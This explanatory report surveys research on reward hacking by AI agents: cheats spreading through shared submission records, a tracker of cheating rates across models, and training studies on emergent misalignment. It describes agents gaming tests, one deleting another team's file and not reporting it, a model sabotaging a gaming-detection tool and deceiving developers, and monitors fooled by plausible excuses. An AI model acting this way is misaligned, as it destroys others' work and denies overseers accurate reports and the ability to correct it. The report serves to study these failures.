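AI agents that work together can also learn about an exploit from one another, even when nobody intends to tell them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which shared a record of their submissions. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although agents rarely cheated when working alone.

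Marking the cheat as rejected was a weak deterrent. In experiments that changed only this label, most agents still copied it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because 33% cheated in another experiment where the record was empty, with no example to copy, and agents had read that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

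Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a different problem with an empty record. There, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat before. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A developer who catches an agent cheating but leaves the attempt in a shared record may therefore spread the exploit. Removing the attempt would be safer than labeling it, unless the exploit no longer works, as with most of the old exploits against the repaired Terminal Bench verifiers.

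### The same errors, but very different models

A general warning changes most models' cheating rates by much less than those rates differ between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

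The table shows the average share of runs in which some of the 20 models cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
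| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom, and the errors in the scenarios can't either, since every model faced the same ones. Gaming therefore depends partly on the model. An error that Gemini 3.8 Flash would usually exploit may do almost no harm when GPT-6.2 Astra does the task.

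A model's rate of gaming varies between tests, so a low rate on one is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a different kind of error. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14% of Gray Swan's runs, opened the planted files in 31% of the command-line tasks when it had no warning, and gamed at least 78% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but its rate on EvilGenie was at most 2%. The order of the models also changes between tests. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues compared on several tests, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but gamed ImpossibleBench least.

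Capability doesn't seem to explain the differences. ImpossibleBench found in 2025 that stronger models generally gamed more, but AISI found no clear trend in its 2026 tests, and the models at the top of Gray Swan's table are among the most capable. AISI concludes that the details of training have a large effect. That fits the contrast between models from the same company, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, although these may also differ in size and other ways.

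Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't game the test by training models on them. A model could still behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, in which case it would misbehave more often in real work than in the test.

### What does a model learn from gaming?

These rates describe finished models. An exploitable error can do more damage during training, because the model may learn something broader than the exploit.

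In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to game coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models and that were vulnerable to those exploits. The model learned to game the tasks. Once it did so in more than 2% of attempts, its scores rose on all six measures of other misbehavior, including deceiving its developers and cooperating with malicious users. When asked to help build a tool for detecting gaming, it tried to make the tool less effective 12% of the time.

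After standard safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Penalizing the gaming during the original training prevented the misbehavior, but developers can only penalize gaming that they detect.

Another remedy was to tell the model during training that gaming was acceptable. Intelligibberish's *Tell Your AI Cheating Is OK* (2026) describes the change as a simple line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. The model still gamed almost every task, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. Training rewarded the same action with or without permission, but with permission the model learned only that this particular shortcut was rewarded, rather than that going against its developers' wishes was.

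This is consistent with the evidence that forbidding gaming reduces it. A ban helps when a finished model would otherwise use an exploit. But if a model in training uses the exploit despite the ban and earns a reward, it is also being rewarded for disobedience. Allowing the exploit limits what the model learns from using it, but the developer still ends up with a model that games the test.

Gaming doesn't always lead to wider misbehavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to game tasks without becoming severely misaligned. The researchers never told these models about the exploits, and used more varied tasks than some earlier work, though probably less realistic ones than Anthropic's. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of gaming in simple conversations. The gaming spread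 to new tasks in that study too, but only some of the models developed other kinds of misbehavior. Gaming therefore seems to spread more reliably to new tasks than to sabotage or deceit.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and as something it can satisfy without doing the work. This hypothesis would explain why gaming carries over to tasks with quite different exploits.

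### Penalties or reasons?

Developers can penalize gaming during training only when they detect it, and automatic monitors miss much of it. In ImpossibleBench, monitoring models caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the bug fixes. They accepted some plausible excuses, such as a claim that a program had to match the faulty test to stay compatible with older software. Penalizing only the gaming that is detected can make the rest harder to detect, because it also rewards a model for hiding it.

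In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic examined another weakness of training on known cases. They tried several ways of improving older Claude models, and tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could act badly. Training on cases like those in the test raised the models' scores but didn't improve their behavior in separate audits. The test had become an imperfect proxy for good behavior, and a developer who watched only the test would have thought the problem was largely solved.

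Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced the model's own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from making the choice oneself. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why. The examples that generalized best gave reasons for good conduct rather than only showing the right action in a familiar situation.

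The result fits Armstrong's idea that an AI should look for the reason behind a correction. It is encouraging for errors nobody has found yet, since a developer can't supply examples of those. But the dilemmas in this study concerned misbehavior in general, and the models didn't have to pass up an exploit that training was rewarding. How well the reasons would work against such a reward is a harder question, because the model would be rewarded each time it used the exploit for as long as the error stayed in the test.
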